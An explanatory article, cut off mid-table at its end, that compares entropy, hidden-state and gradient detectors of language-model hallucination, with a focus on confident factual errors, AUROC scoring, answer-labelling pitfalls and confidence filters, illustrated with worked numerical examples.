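# Comparing entropy, hidden-state and gradient detectors of hallucination on confident factual errors

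## What a hallucination detector does and why confident errors are hard to catch

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots answer questions by continuing them. Some of the answers are false, but these usually read as fluently as true ones, so readers can't identify them by style. A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be false. Its user can pick a cut-off and send answers that score above it to a person or a search engine for checking.

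Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, which works as long as the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Confident errors are harder to catch because the model gives a false answer with high probability or repeats it each time someone asks. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these "stubborn hallucinations". One of their examples concerns teletext, which sent pages of text to television sets along with the broadcast signal. Asked for the world's first teletext service, Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers "Oracle". The right answer is Ceefax, the BBC's service. Oracle was its rival on the commercial channel ITV.

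### What counts as a hallucination, and how common it is

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. It separates factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts (such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia), from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's instructions or material. For the detectors compared here, a hallucination is a false answer to a short factual question that the model answers from memory. This definition excludes contradicting a supplied document, ignoring an instruction, including a stray false sentence in a long essay, and declining to answer.

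Current models still often make such errors on hard questions. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong guesses and lets a model decline to answer. The test is closed-book, meaning that the model has no web search and must answer from its own knowledge (Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, the highest accuracy it had measured. The model answered 72.6% of the remaining questions wrongly, or about 24% of all questions (0.328 × 0.726), and mostly declined the rest.

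Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the revised question set. The firm calculates this rate over only the responses that were not correct, so the model answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. The benchmark tests specialist knowledge, so neither figure is a rate for everyday use, and neither measures how many of the wrong answers were confident.

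### From a question to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama-3). The softmax function turns the logits z into next-token probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the logits after the teletext question are 5 for "Oracle", 3 for "Ceefax" and 1 for "Prestel", another British information service. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

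Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at every step, so the same question always produces the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. In a hundred runs of the invented example, it would pick "Oracle" about 87 times and "Ceefax" about 12. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 2, the three probabilities flatten to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.1, the chance of drawing "Ceefax" falls to about two in a billion, so sampling is almost identical to greedy decoding. Liew and colleagues generate the main answer, the one the detector has to judge, at temperature 0.1, then draw five more at 1.0 to see whether they agree with it.

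The model uses a stack of layers to compute the logits from the question. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer then updates every token's list, using the lists of earlier tokens. The list for a given token after a given layer is a hidden state, and its numbers are activations. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. To predict the next token, the model takes only the latest token's hidden state after the last layer, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Much of what the layers compute therefore never appears in the answer, so researchers search the hidden states for signs of error.

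The layers use billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are fixed after training. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithm of each token's probability. In the invented case, the loss is 0.14 if the target is "Oracle" and 2.14 if it is "Ceefax". The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. In training, the text supplies the target. A detector doesn't have the true answer, so Liew and colleagues use the model's own main answer as the target and take the gradient of that loss. But the derivative of this loss with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, here −0.13, which shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence grows, whether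 or not the answer is true.

### Three kinds of detector and the access they need

An *output-entropy detector* measures how spread out the model's outputs are, using token probabilities or the disagreement among several sampled answers. Versions that compare samples can work from text alone, so they run on any chatbot, while the others need a service that returns token probabilities.

A *hidden-representation detector* uses the model's activations. It either feeds them to a probe, which is a small classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong, or computes a statistic that describes the geometry of the hidden states. It needs access to the activations as the model runs, so outsiders can normally use it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

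A *gradient detector* takes derivatives of a loss or a probability with respect to the model's parameters or inputs, and turns their size or instability into a score. It needs access to the model's weights, and enough memory and time for a backward pass, which computes the gradients.

Papers often shorten this to "black-box" and "white-box" methods, but the labels can mislead. Liew and colleagues classify all methods that rely on token probabilities as black-box, yet those methods don't work with a service that returns only text. It is safer to check exactly which inputs each detector needs.

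Outsiders cannot compute gradients through Claude or Gemini, so nearly all published comparisons use open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It is still unclear how far the results apply to the largest systems.

Entropy, hidden-state and gradient detectors all work without consulting outside sources. Alansari and Luqman judge checking answers against such sources effective for factual errors but very sensitive to the quality of the sources. That approach would probably be better for a question about teletext. Detectors that use only the model matter where no good source exists, or where searching for every answer would cost too much.

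### Scoring a detector with AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors the detector catches against the share of correct answers it flags by mistake, at every cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually scores correct answers higher than errors.

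Suppose an output-entropy detector scores three errors at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three correct answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair an error with a correct answer.

| | Correct answer, 0.5 | Correct answer, 0.3 | Correct answer, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, 0.9 | error higher | error higher | error higher |
| Error, 0.6 | error higher | error higher | error higher |
| Error, 0.2 | error lower | error lower | error higher |

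The error scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Many published detectors do no better.

The model showed little uncertainty about the error that scored 0.2, as with "Oracle". If we count the model as confident when the score is 0.3 or less, the confident subset contains this error and two correct answers (0.3 and 0.1). The error scores higher than one of the two correct answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. With the same scores as before, the detector does no better than chance on confident answers, so all of its apparent skill came from the uncertain errors. Six invented answers prove nothing about real detectors, but the arithmetic is the same with six thousand, which is why confident errors should be tested separately.

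### Why "Oracle" looks like knowledge

Liew and colleagues divide factual errors by how stable they are. In a transient hallucination, the model lacks the fact and spreads its probability over many candidates, so repeated sampling gives a different answer each time. Output-entropy detectors suit this case well. In a stubborn hallucination, the samples converge on one wrong answer.

"Oracle" comes from a set of trivia questions that the researchers filtered to keep only those on which Llama-3-8B's sampled answers agreed in meaning. The same set includes a question about the lowest level of the atmosphere, which the model correctly answers with "troposphere". Both answers are short, fluent and of the right type, and the model would mostly repeat them if asked again. A person who didn't know the facts would have no reason to doubt one more than the other.

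The probabilities offer little help because they do not measure truth. Training teaches the model to predict which token is likely to come next in text like its training data, and cross-entropy contains no term for whether that text is accurate. Passages about early teletext often mention Oracle and Ceefax together, so a model could easily learn a strong link between "first teletext service" and the wrong one. This explanation is a guess, since the paper does not trace this particular answer back to training text, but it shows how an error can get the same high probability as a fact.

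Liew and colleagues define a stubborn hallucination as a false answer for which adding a little random noise to the question's embeddings hardly changes the model's output distribution. Specifically, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, must stay below a small threshold. Well-learned facts pass this stability test too. Liew and colleagues conclude that entropy-based detection is "inherently blind" to confident errors.

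That claim is too strong for real data. In their own tests on confident subsets, semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, reached AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71. These scores are weak but better than guessing, probably because answers that pass a filter for agreement still differ slightly in how uncertain the model is. Alansari and Luqman make the more cautious claim that uncertainty-based methods often fail when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

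The case for looking inside the model depends on the assumption that errors and facts arise differently even when the outputs match. Liew and colleagues hypothesise that many overlapping features learned from varied contexts support a fact, while a confident error depends on a narrow memorised pattern that a small disturbance can disrupt. Their gradient detector is meant to measure that fragility. Hidden-representation detectors rely on a looser assumption, that the activations differ in some usable way.

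This assumption can fail in two ways. A model may have memorised a rare but true fact from a handful of passages, and Liew and colleagues accept that their detector may flag such facts as errors. A popular misconception may also appear in so many contexts that it is as broadly supported in the model as any true fact, and the detector might then find no fragility. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the paper's gradient detector scored between 0.66 and 0.70 on three models. Some sign of fragility therefore seems to remain, though a faint one, and the test covered all errors, not only confident ones.

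## Choosing questions and labelling answers right or wrong

To test a detector, researchers need answers labelled right or wrong. They choose questions that come with reference answers, have the model answer them, and label each answer by comparing it with the reference. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did this in the usual way for short answers. They told the model to answer "as briefly as possible", put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting; a zero-shot prompt has none), and decoded the main answer greedily. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 for the detectors that compare samples.

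Labelling is the step that goes wrong most easily, and wrong labels do the most damage among confident answers.

### The question sets

Most comparisons use TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. TriviaQA contains questions from trivia enthusiasts, usually with a short name as the answer. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. Its closed-book version, NQ-Open, keeps only the question and a short answer. SQuAD was designed as a reading test, and its questions are about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. Detector researchers often leave the paragraph out, so the model has to answer from memory. Without the paragraph, some questions no longer make clear which event or person they are about.

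In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on all three sets without passages or solved examples. The model got 71% of the TriviaQA questions right, 43% of NQ-Open and 25% of SQuAD. When Kossen and colleagues added the accompanying passages to TriviaQA questions, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%. A test with passages mostly measures reading, so its results are weak evidence about errors of memory.

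PopQA covers people and things from the famous to the obscure, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Judging Against the Reference* as largely "who" questions. It is useful for testing whether a detector flags facts merely because they are rare, a weakness that Liew and colleagues acknowledge in their gradient detector.

TruthfulQA uses questions about common misconceptions to test whether a model repeats them. HaluEval tests whether a system can recognise a hallucination in text it receives. Its question-answering part pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one that ChatGPT was prompted to write.

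### Why each model needs its own labels

A false answer written by ChatGPT is not an error made by the model under test. If that model would have answered "Ceefax" to the teletext question but the benchmark supplies "Oracle", the model gives "Oracle" a low probability, and a detector that reads token probabilities flags it easily. The detector has then identified text the model would not have written, which is a different and easier task than detecting the model's own errors. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's own samples, so it doesn't depend on the supplied answer. A probe could also learn to recognise how ChatGPT writes when asked for a falsehood. Above all, ready-written answers may not include any of the model's confident errors, which only its own outputs can show.

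Liew and colleagues make the same argument for labelling each model's own answers, because Llama-2 may get a TriviaQA question wrong that Mistral-7B gets right. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave the same 300 questions to three models and had a person label the answers. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 38% of the questions, Llama-3-8B on 45% and Mistral-7B on 51%.

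Changing the prompt also changes the labels. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 43% of NQ-Open correctly with no examples in the prompt but only 29% with five, largely because it declined to answer 692 questions instead of 139. Anyone who changes the model, the prompt or the temperature has to label the answers again.

### Word overlap and BERTScore

The simplest labeller is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human labels on 141 answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

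Word-overlap scores are more forgiving. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision, P) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps. The researcher then picks a cut-off and counts answers below it as errors. Janiak and colleagues use 0.3, while Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use 0.5 in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*.

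Janiak and colleagues give two examples of mislabelled answers. In the first, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". One of the answer's twelve words matches, so P is 1/12, R is 1 and the score is 0.15, and the correct answer counts as an error. In the second, a model is asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had and replies "23 episodes", where the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the false answer passes both cut-offs.

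Changing the ROUGE-L cut-off improves agreement with human labels only a little. Valjakka and colleagues found that the cut-offs that agreed best with their human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the customary values. Even at these cut-offs, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was only 0.40 to 0.48.

BERTScore compares words by their embeddings in a language model, so synonyms can match. Liew and colleagues use it to label answers for their main results, with F1 as a second labeller, and state no cut-off for either. Janiak and colleagues tested how well BERTScore and ROUGE, which measures word overlap, separated answers that an LLM judge had labelled wrong from those it had labelled right. With zero-shot prompts, BERTScore did worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 on Llama's answers and 0.73 on Mistral's, against 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE. A likely reason is that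 a wrong answer of the right type, such as one British teletext service in place of another, has an embedding close to that of the reference.

### What happens to detectors when the labels improve

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then labels the answer right or wrong. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and checked its labels against those of three annotators, who each labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80).

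The annotators confirmed 40.1% of the errors that ROUGE marked and 73.6% of those that the judge marked. Each labeller caught 95.7% of the real errors. These figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, in which ROUGE flagged 167 answers and the judge 91, so ROUGE would have wrongly rejected 100 correct answers and the judge 24. The researchers deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both might do better on an ordinary sample, but the comparison still clearly favours the judge.

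They then scored the same detectors with each set of labels. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open with zero-shot prompts. Perplexity is high when the answer's tokens have low probability on average. EigenScore and effective rank measure how spread out the hidden states are.

| Score | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
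| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy rises from last place to first, while perplexity falls from a fairly good score to one not far above guessing. Janiak and colleagues report perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%.

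The top row of the table shows the reason for most of the change. Mistral often gave long answers despite being instructed to be brief, and ROUGE penalises length, so the model's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE but 39.0% by the judge. At least a third of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were therefore correct by the judge's labels. Because ROUGE marked long answers wrong whether or not they were true, any score that rises with length looked like a good detector.

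Replacing ROUGE labels with better ones sometimes raises a detector's score. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the score for perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and the score for semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. Old results based on ROUGE labels can therefore be too high or too low, and the inflation is worst where the model is verbose.

### Answer length as a rival detector

Length remains a problem even with good labels, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. Janiak and colleagues tested length as a detector with few-shot prompts and judge labels, averaging over the three question sets. For Mistral, the mean length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than EigenScore (0.694) and effective rank (0.697) and close to semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.747 for EigenScore and 0.773 for semantic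 entropy.

Some detectors may be measuring little besides answer length. The correlation between EigenScore and answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and for effective rank it was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy correlated less with length, at 0.44 and 0.63. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding any information, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 with ROUGE labels.

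Answer length should be less useful for detecting confident errors, since "Oracle" and "troposphere" are both one word. But Janiak and colleagues did not test confident answers separately, so a comparison of detectors should include length as a baseline.

### The judge's own faults

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models and compared seven judges with human labels. One prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the reference did not support. Another told it to flag only claims that contradicted the reference or were factually false. The two prompts can lead to different labels when a model gives the right answer and adds a true detail that the short reference lacks. With the first prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged such answers indiscriminately, and its kappa with the human labels was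 between 0.02 and 0.31. With the second, its kappa was between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with both prompts.

A small judge model is risky even with the better prompt. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Human labels are not fully reliable either. Two annotators in the same study agreed on 271 of 300 answers, so about one label in ten is open to dispute.

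A judge's own beliefs can also affect its grading. Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference anyway. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge might therefore accept a popular misconception because it shares that misconception with the model under test. However, on NQ-Open questions that a judge had answered wrongly, it graded about as accurately when the reference was correct as when the reference was the judge's own wrong answer, which somewhat eases this concern.

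A judge that follows an incomplete reference can mark correct answers wrong. Feng and colleagues had people fact-check a sample of answers from EVOUNA, a published collection with labels based on references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A judge that saw only the references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Their grader, FactForm, also uses Wikipedia passages. Its average error on new answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight older methods.

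Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's average score could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between detectors. Using four judges and averaging the resulting AUROCs roughly halved that deviation. They also showed that the choice of labeller can make a detector look much better. Perplexity ranked among the top three detectors in 12.5% of their tests with averaged judges, but in 44.4% when they picked the labeller that gave it the best results.

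Finally, labels from a language model may make detectors built on language models look better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found this effect in experiments that supplied documents to the model, so the size of the effect may differ when a model answers from memory.

### What to do with refusals

When a model replies that it doesn't know, Janiak and colleagues count the reply as a hallucination, while Valjakka and colleagues count it as not hallucinated. This choice can change a result considerably. Llama-3.1-8B declined 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions with few-shot prompts, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as errors. A detector could raise its score there just by recognising the phrase "I don't have enough information".

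Refusals can also end up in the confident subset, because a model that refuses a question every time is perfectly consistent. It is best to label refusals separately, remove them before scoring and report their number.

### Label noise among confident answers

Liew and colleagues print five sample answers by Llama-3-8B from their filtered TriviaQA set, two of which, "Oracle" and "GED", are labelled wrong. "GED" was the answer to a question about what certificate people often earn after graduating from high school. It is debatable, because the GED is an American qualification for people who did not finish high school, but the reference answer, "elementary school education certificate", is plainly wrong. Their gradient detector gave "GED" the highest score of the five, 102 against 87 for "Oracle", so it was credited with catching an error that depends on a faulty reference.

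Labelling mistakes of this kind are likely to be concentrated among the answers counted as confident errors. When a model has learned a correct answer that the reference list lacks, it gives that answer with high probability and repeats it across samples, so an automatic labeller counts it as a confident error.

Real errors are also scarcer among confident answers, so a few bad labels make up a larger share. Suppose a model is confident about 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct and 100 wrong, and the labeller wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. That adds 45 false "errors" to the 100 real ones, so 31% of the 145 are actually correct. A perfect detector scores every real error above every correct answer. But it has no reason to score the 45 above the other correct answers, so it wins only half of those comparisons:

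AUROC = (100 × 1 + 45 × 0.5) / 145 ≈ 0.845

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would appear to have 0.64. If the 1,000 answers were half right and half wrong, the same 5% of bad labels would lower a perfect detector's AUROC much less, to 0.976. If exact match were the labeller, with the 42% rejection rate that Feng and colleagues measured, a perfect detector would score only about 0.60 on the confident answers.

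This calculation assumes that labelling errors are spread randomly among the correct answers. If they occur mainly in long answers, as with ROUGE, scores rise for detectors that track answer length and fall for the others, which can change the detectors' ranking.

The remedy is practical because the confident subset contains few answers labelled wrong. In the example, people would have to check 145 answers, looking up the facts without seeing the detectors' scores. They should also check a random sample of the answers labelled right. If 4% of the 855 answers with that label were wrong, as in the EVOUNA estimate, the labeller would have missed about 34 confident errors.

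## Collecting the confident errors

Labelled answers still include both confident and unconfident errors. To test detectors on the confident ones, researchers have to choose a measure of confidence, a cut-off, and a set of correct answers for comparison. Some also require evidence that the model knows the right answer. These choices differ between studies and affect the results.

Separating out the confident errors matters more as models grow, because they make up a larger share of what the models get wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors on SciQ, a set of science questions, for Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer with size, while confident errors, which the model repeated every time, stayed about as common or rose slightly.

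### Five ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gives its answer, though researchers often use only the first token's probability. A second measure is the gap in probability between the most probable first token and the runner-up. A third is agreement, the share of repeated samples that mean the same as the main answer. Semantic entropy is computed from the same kind of samples and is zero when they all agree in meaning. Researchers can also reword the question and check whether the answer stays the same.

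These measures select different errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, list one confident error from each of six models on Natural Questions:

| Model | Answer labelled wrong | First-token probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | species richness | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | mutation | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-Instruct | Molly Parker | 0.89 | 0.23 |
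| Llama-Instruct | hydrogen gas | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-Instruct | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A probability cut-off of 0.8 would select the last three answers. An entropy cut-off of 0.1 would drop "Molly Parker" and add "species richness" and "Miley Cyrus". Only two of the six pass both. (Two of the labels are also doubtful. Ecologists do call the number of species in an area species richness, and Molly Parker did play the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*.)

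Different spellings of one answer can produce a low first-token probability alongside zero entropy. Suppose a model answers the teletext question with "Oracle" at 0.45, "oracle" at 0.40 and "Ceefax" at 0.15. The first-token probability is only 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, yet 85% of samples name the same wrong service. When two answers begin with the same token, the first-token probability can be high even though the samples disagree. A model that wrongly names Henry VIII as king of England in 1500 might give "Henry" a probability of 0.97 and then divide the next token's probability between "VIII" and "VII". Simhi and colleagues use the first token because they found that later tokens often have high probability whether or not the answer is right. That choice is reasonable on average, but it would miss the uncertainty in the Henry example.

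Stability under rewording is a harder test than repetition. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, asked the same questions with different prompts and compared the confident errors. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, only 26% to 41% of the Natural Questions errors that were confident under either of two prompts were confident under both, averaged over pairs of prompts. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5% to 14%, so the confident errors are not just noise, but most of them depend on the wording.

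Some researchers use "confident" in another sense. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt in words. This matches what a reader sees, since an unhedged "Oracle" gives no cue to check it. But the model might answer "Prestel" on the next try, in which case an output-entropy detector would easily catch the error. The usage is also far from standard. Of the 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title that Kim and colleagues audited, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

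### Selecting by agreement among samples

Liew and colleagues formally define a stubborn hallucination by its stability under noise, which doesn't guarantee confidence. A model that splits its probability evenly among ten answers, and keeps doing so under noise, also meets this definition.

Liew and colleagues built their test set by drawing five samples per question at temperature 1 and keeping the questions on which the model showed "high semantic consistency", whether its answer was right or wrong. They don't state how much agreement they required, how many questions remained or what share of the answers were wrong. For a separate analysis of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, they also required an output probability above 80%.

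Tan and colleagues draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and count an error as "self-consistent" only if all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer. To compare meanings, they use a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.

### What five matching answers prove

If a model gives an answer with probability p and the samples are independent, all n samples match that answer with probability pⁿ. If the filter requires all five samples to match, an answer with probability 0.8 passes 33% of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.328), and one with probability 0.6 passes 8% of the time. Chance therefore partly determines which answers end up in the subset.

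The same formula shows that a short run of matches is weak evidence of a high probability. If the true probability were 0.55, five matches in a row would happen 5% of the time, so five matching samples show with 95% confidence only that the probability exceeds 0.55. Ten show that it exceeds 0.74, and twenty that it exceeds 0.86. Showing that it exceeds 0.9 takes 29 samples.

Allowing one of the five samples to differ loosens the filter considerably. An answer that the model gives 80% of the time then passes 74% of the time, and one that it gives half the time passes 19% of the time.

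Temperature matters as much as the number of samples. In the invented example used earlier to explain the softmax, "Oracle" had a probability of 0.867 at temperature 1, so five samples would all be "Oracle" 49% of the time. Tan and colleagues' rule requires 15 samples to agree at temperature 0.5, where the probability of "Oracle" rises to 0.98 and all 15 would agree 76% of the time. This answer is therefore more likely to pass their rule than to get five out of five at temperature 1. An uncertain answer is much less likely to pass. If an answer has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and its only alternative has 0.4, it passes the 15-sample rule only 0.4% of the time. The 15-sample rule thus separates confident answers from uncertain ones more sharply. Counts of confident errors from different papers aren't comparable unless the temperatures match.

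### Why entropy still works inside the subset

A loose filter keeps answers that differ in confidence, and an output-entropy detector can use those differences. Suppose a model gives each answer with a probability of either 0.95 (sure) or 0.70 (half-sure). Of its 1,000 correct answers, 800 are sure and 200 half-sure. Of its 500 errors, 100 are sure and 400 half-sure. The table shows what remains when the filter requires every sample to match, and the AUROC of a detector that uses only each answer's probability.

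| Filter | Correct answers kept | Errors kept | Share of errors | AUROC from confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 653 | 145 | 18% | 0.71 |
| 10 of 10 | 485 | 71 | 13% | 0.57 |
| 20 of 20 | 287 | 36 | 11% | 0.50 |

After the five-sample filter, 46% of the remaining errors are half-sure, compared with 5% of the remaining correct answers. A detector can use that difference without measuring whether an answer is true. Removing the difference takes about twenty samples, which leaves only 36 errors. Real answers don't fall into two levels of confidence, but the same trade-off between a strict filter and a large subset applies.

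This probably explains why semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on the questions that Liew and colleagues filtered, where they expected it to be uninformative. Discrete semantic entropy, which only counts how many samples fall into each group of meanings, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.76. If the filter required all five samples to match, and the researchers computed discrete entropy from those same five, it would have been zero for every question and the AUROC exactly 0.5. So either the filter let through questions whose samples disagreed, or the entropy came from other samples, or the two steps grouped the answers differently. Grouping is certainly noisy, as Liew and colleagues note that "Golf" and "A good golf player" can raise the entropy although the answer hasn't changed.

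A detector that uses only confidence cannot distinguish true statements from false ones when their confidence is equal. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves a theorem about an idealised system with limited memory that must estimate how likely each statement is to be a fact. The system's best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, and to give some false statements that same confidence. No cut-off can then reject those false statements without rejecting every fact. Language models do not fit this idealisation exactly, and the five-sample subset is far from the limit the theorem describes.

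The entropy score is therefore a useful check on the filter. If semantic entropy computed from fresh samples still reaches 0.7, the subset contains many answers the model was only fairly sure of, and another detector's success there may come partly from the same remaining differences in confidence.

### Confident correct answers

AUROC compares errors with correct answers, so the subset needs both, selected by the same rule. Liew and colleagues select both this way. Tan and colleagues pair the errors with an equal number of correct answers, but describe a consistency filter only for the errors.

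With that pairing, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets, mostly below chance. The selection can produce such scores by itself. Suppose the researchers select only errors with zero entropy, while 28% of the correct answers have entropy above zero. Each error then scores lower than 28% of the correct answers and ties with the other 72%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 / 2 = 0.36. The detector ranks errors below correct answers only because the test compares very confident errors with unselected correct answers.

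Other detectors can have the same problem. Because gradients tend to shrink as confidence grows, a gradient detector would also tend to score hand-picked confident errors below ordinary correct answers. Such a test shows how a detector would treat confident errors in everyday use, where they are mixed with correct answers of all kinds, but it can't show whether the detector picks up anything beyond confidence. Filtering both groups by the same rule narrows the difference in confidence between them, as the table shows, but removing that difference requires a matched-confidence test.

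### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be sure of a false answer because it never learned the true one, or it may give a false answer to a question it can normally get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues study only the second kind of error, which they call CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

The researchers first test whether the model knows the answer to each question. The model answers six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5, with three solved examples in the prompt. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six replies match the reference answer exactly. The researchers then put a short passage before the question and ask again. In one version, the user is a child who wants help with a school project. In another, a weak student called Bob is taking a hard test, and the passage contains spelling mistakes.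 If the greedy answer is now wrong, the model has made an error despite knowing the answer. Because exact matching rejects many correct answers, the researchers also remove doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the reference answer. These make up between 10% and 45% of the candidate errors.

The last step is to set a certainty threshold for each measure. The chosen threshold minimises the number of errors above it plus the number of correct answers below it. Suppose three errors have certainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three correct answers have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. No threshold does better than 0.45, which misplaces only the error at 0.9. That error counts as confident because its certainty is above the threshold.

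The ratio of correct answers to errors affects this calculation. Mistral made 691 such errors on TriviaQA with the child prompt, against 18,916 correct answers. With 27 times as many correct answers as errors, the best cut-off is low enough to keep nearly all the correct answers above it, and many errors then count as confident. Simhi and colleagues therefore use equal numbers of each, which raises the cut-off so that fewer errors count as confident.

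A cut-off chosen this way can correspond to different levels of confidence. For Mistral with the child prompt, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, which is hardly certain in the everyday sense, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. For Mistral-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors reached 0.9. A comparison of the two models should therefore include the probabilities themselves as well as the share of errors above each model's cut-off.

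*HACK* extends this work into a classification of errors by knowledge and certainty:

| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
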